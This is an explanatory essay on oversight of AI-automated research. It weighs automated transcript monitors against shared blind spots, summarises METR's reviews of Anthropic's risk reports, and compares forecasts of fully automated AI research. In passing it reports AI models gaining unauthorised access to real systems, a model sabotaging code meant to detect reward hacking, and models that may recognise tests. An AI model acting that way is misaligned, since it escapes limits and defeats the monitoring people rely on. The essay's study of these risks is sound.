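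None of these figures measures how much research has sped up. OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than ever in August, but they also had much more computing power. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, warns that companies mostly report successes, which makes their examples hard to generalise from. Faster improvement in models' measured abilities would be better evidence, but it appears only after the faster research has produced a stronger model.

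### The case for automated monitors

Without an AI monitor, no one would read most training attempts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, including records from RL environments, which Anthropic ran after learning that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute each, one person working full-time would have needed about 77 years to read the flagged transcripts and about 4,000 years to read the whole collection. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

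Chan and colleagues add that AI agents are in some ways easier to supervise than people. Agents leave detailed logs, written reasoning and a record of their internal calculations. A company can also monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. If agents take over routine programming, researchers could spend more time checking results, though Chan and colleagues concede that researchers might use that time to make models more capable instead.

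On this reading, oversight has grown. The pathologists who labelled soybean plants could read a few dozen rules, but nobody could read the millions of attempts that automated checks can now examine. A person sampling a few hundred attempts would probably have missed Cursor's leftover files, for example.

### The case that monitors share blind spots

A second check helps only if it catches what the first one misses:

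P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first did)

Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of hacks. If their failures are unrelated, only 1% of hacks get past both. If the second check misses half of what the first one misses, 5% get through. If both miss the same hacks, the second check adds nothing and 10% get through.

There is reason to expect overlap, because companies train their models on similar data with similar methods and often use one version of a model to monitor another. Claude reviewed the transcripts of Claude models, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risks from Claude. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A monitor could also fail on purpose. In Anthropic's 2025 experiment on reward hacking, the model tried to sabotage code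 for detecting such behaviour in 12% of attempts when researchers asked it to work on that code. The model had learned to cheat in an artificial setup, so the percentage is weak evidence about released models, but the experiment shows that the failure is possible.

A search can also fail because it leaves out some of the data. Anthropic's first AI search for security incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set in which the models also had internet access. That set contained one of the four incidents. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR for an outside review. The later, much larger search was also limited, because Claude reviewed only what the first scan flagged.

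Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. Suppose a team makes 100 changes to its code a day and reviews 80 of them. With AI, it makes 1,000 and reviews 400. The team now reviews five times as many changes, but the number left unreviewed has risen from 20 to 600. If AI monitors check those 600, the result depends on how many faults they miss and whether people would have caught them.

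That makes measured miss rates matter more than the number of transcripts read. Companies can estimate miss rates by planting known hacks, but only for the kinds of hack someone has thought of. The cases from Cursor and Anthropic strongly support using automated monitors, but they give little reason to rely on them alone.

### What outside reviewers concluded

METR has examined whether Anthropic can show that its checks are good enough. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered the company's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from models pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would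 prevent it.

They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The internal version included some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This supports the blind-spot reading more than the other, with some reservations. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers did not test the monitors themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. If their reasoning is right, the low risk is temporary, because models are becoming more capable.

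In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was low. METR had much more access to internal data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research.

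### Forecasts of research without people

If AI systems did all the research, people would no longer choose the tasks, write the graders or decide which warnings to investigate. In his 2026 essay *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance at 60% or more that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement.

His evidence comes from tests on parts of the job. On SWE-Bench, which uses real software problems, the best score rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. Anthropic also asks its models to speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A human researcher would need 4 to 8 hours to make it four times faster. AI was weaker at improving small language models after pre-training, where the best agents reached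 average scores of 25 to 28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by people.

Clark assumes that AI advances mostly through methodical engineering, in which people enlarge a system, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. He doubted that AI could yet come up with radically new ideas but thought it might not need to. There is now less reason for that doubt, since AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics. His assumption about engineering is also questionable. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer and a better balance between parameters and data accounted for most of the algorithmic progress in language models up to 2023, which suggests that a few good ideas matter a great deal.

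Clark also worries about errors that build up as each system trains the next. A method of alignment that works 99.9% of the time would be 95% reliable after 50 generations and about 61% after 500:

0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95 and 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

In this calculation, every error is permanent. Monitoring that caught and corrected some of the errors would slow the decline, unless the monitors had inherited the same errors.

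The AI Futures Project's "AI 2027" scenario, published in April 2025, describes automation arriving sooner, with AI systems overtaking the best human AI researchers during 2027. It assumes that AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI that speeds it up further. The scenario therefore depends on each improvement being large enough to bring the next one forward.

On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the environment company Mechanize, argued against a rapid intelligence explosion and said he expected full automation to take decades. Chan and colleagues cite work by Erdil and Matthew Barnett on computing as a bottleneck. If experiments need scarce chips, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for them. The dates in these forecasts aren't directly comparable because they refer to different events, but Erdil is clearly less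 confident that faster programming and more ideas will be enough.

Participants in the CSET workshop disagreed along similar lines. Toner and colleagues describe four ways in which automation could proceed.

| Model | Assumption | Pace of progress | People's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI takes over every kind of research work, and bottlenecks soon give way | Keeps accelerating | Falls towards zero |
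| Fizzle | AI takes over more and more, but extra research effort yields too little | Levels off fairly early | Shrinks |
| Amdahl's law | Some work resists automation | Limited by that work | Remains close |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do | Possibly very fast | Remains central |

Amdahl's law comes from computing. If AI does a share p of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

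1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

If 90% of the work is done 100 times faster, research speeds up only 9-fold overall. If 99% is, it speeds up 50-fold. Much of the dispute is about that last tenth of the work. People who expect an explosion think faster research will soon automate it too, while people who expect a plateau think it is a different kind of work, with vague goals and results that are hard to check.

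Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain away results that seem to favour the other. For example, OpenAI's figures show that agents did very little high-level planning in 2026, which could mean that planning is hard to automate or just that it will be automated last. Choosing research directions is at the top of the workshop's ladder of research skills, and Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for it. They warn that there may be little evidence of progress on such skills until shortly before full automation.
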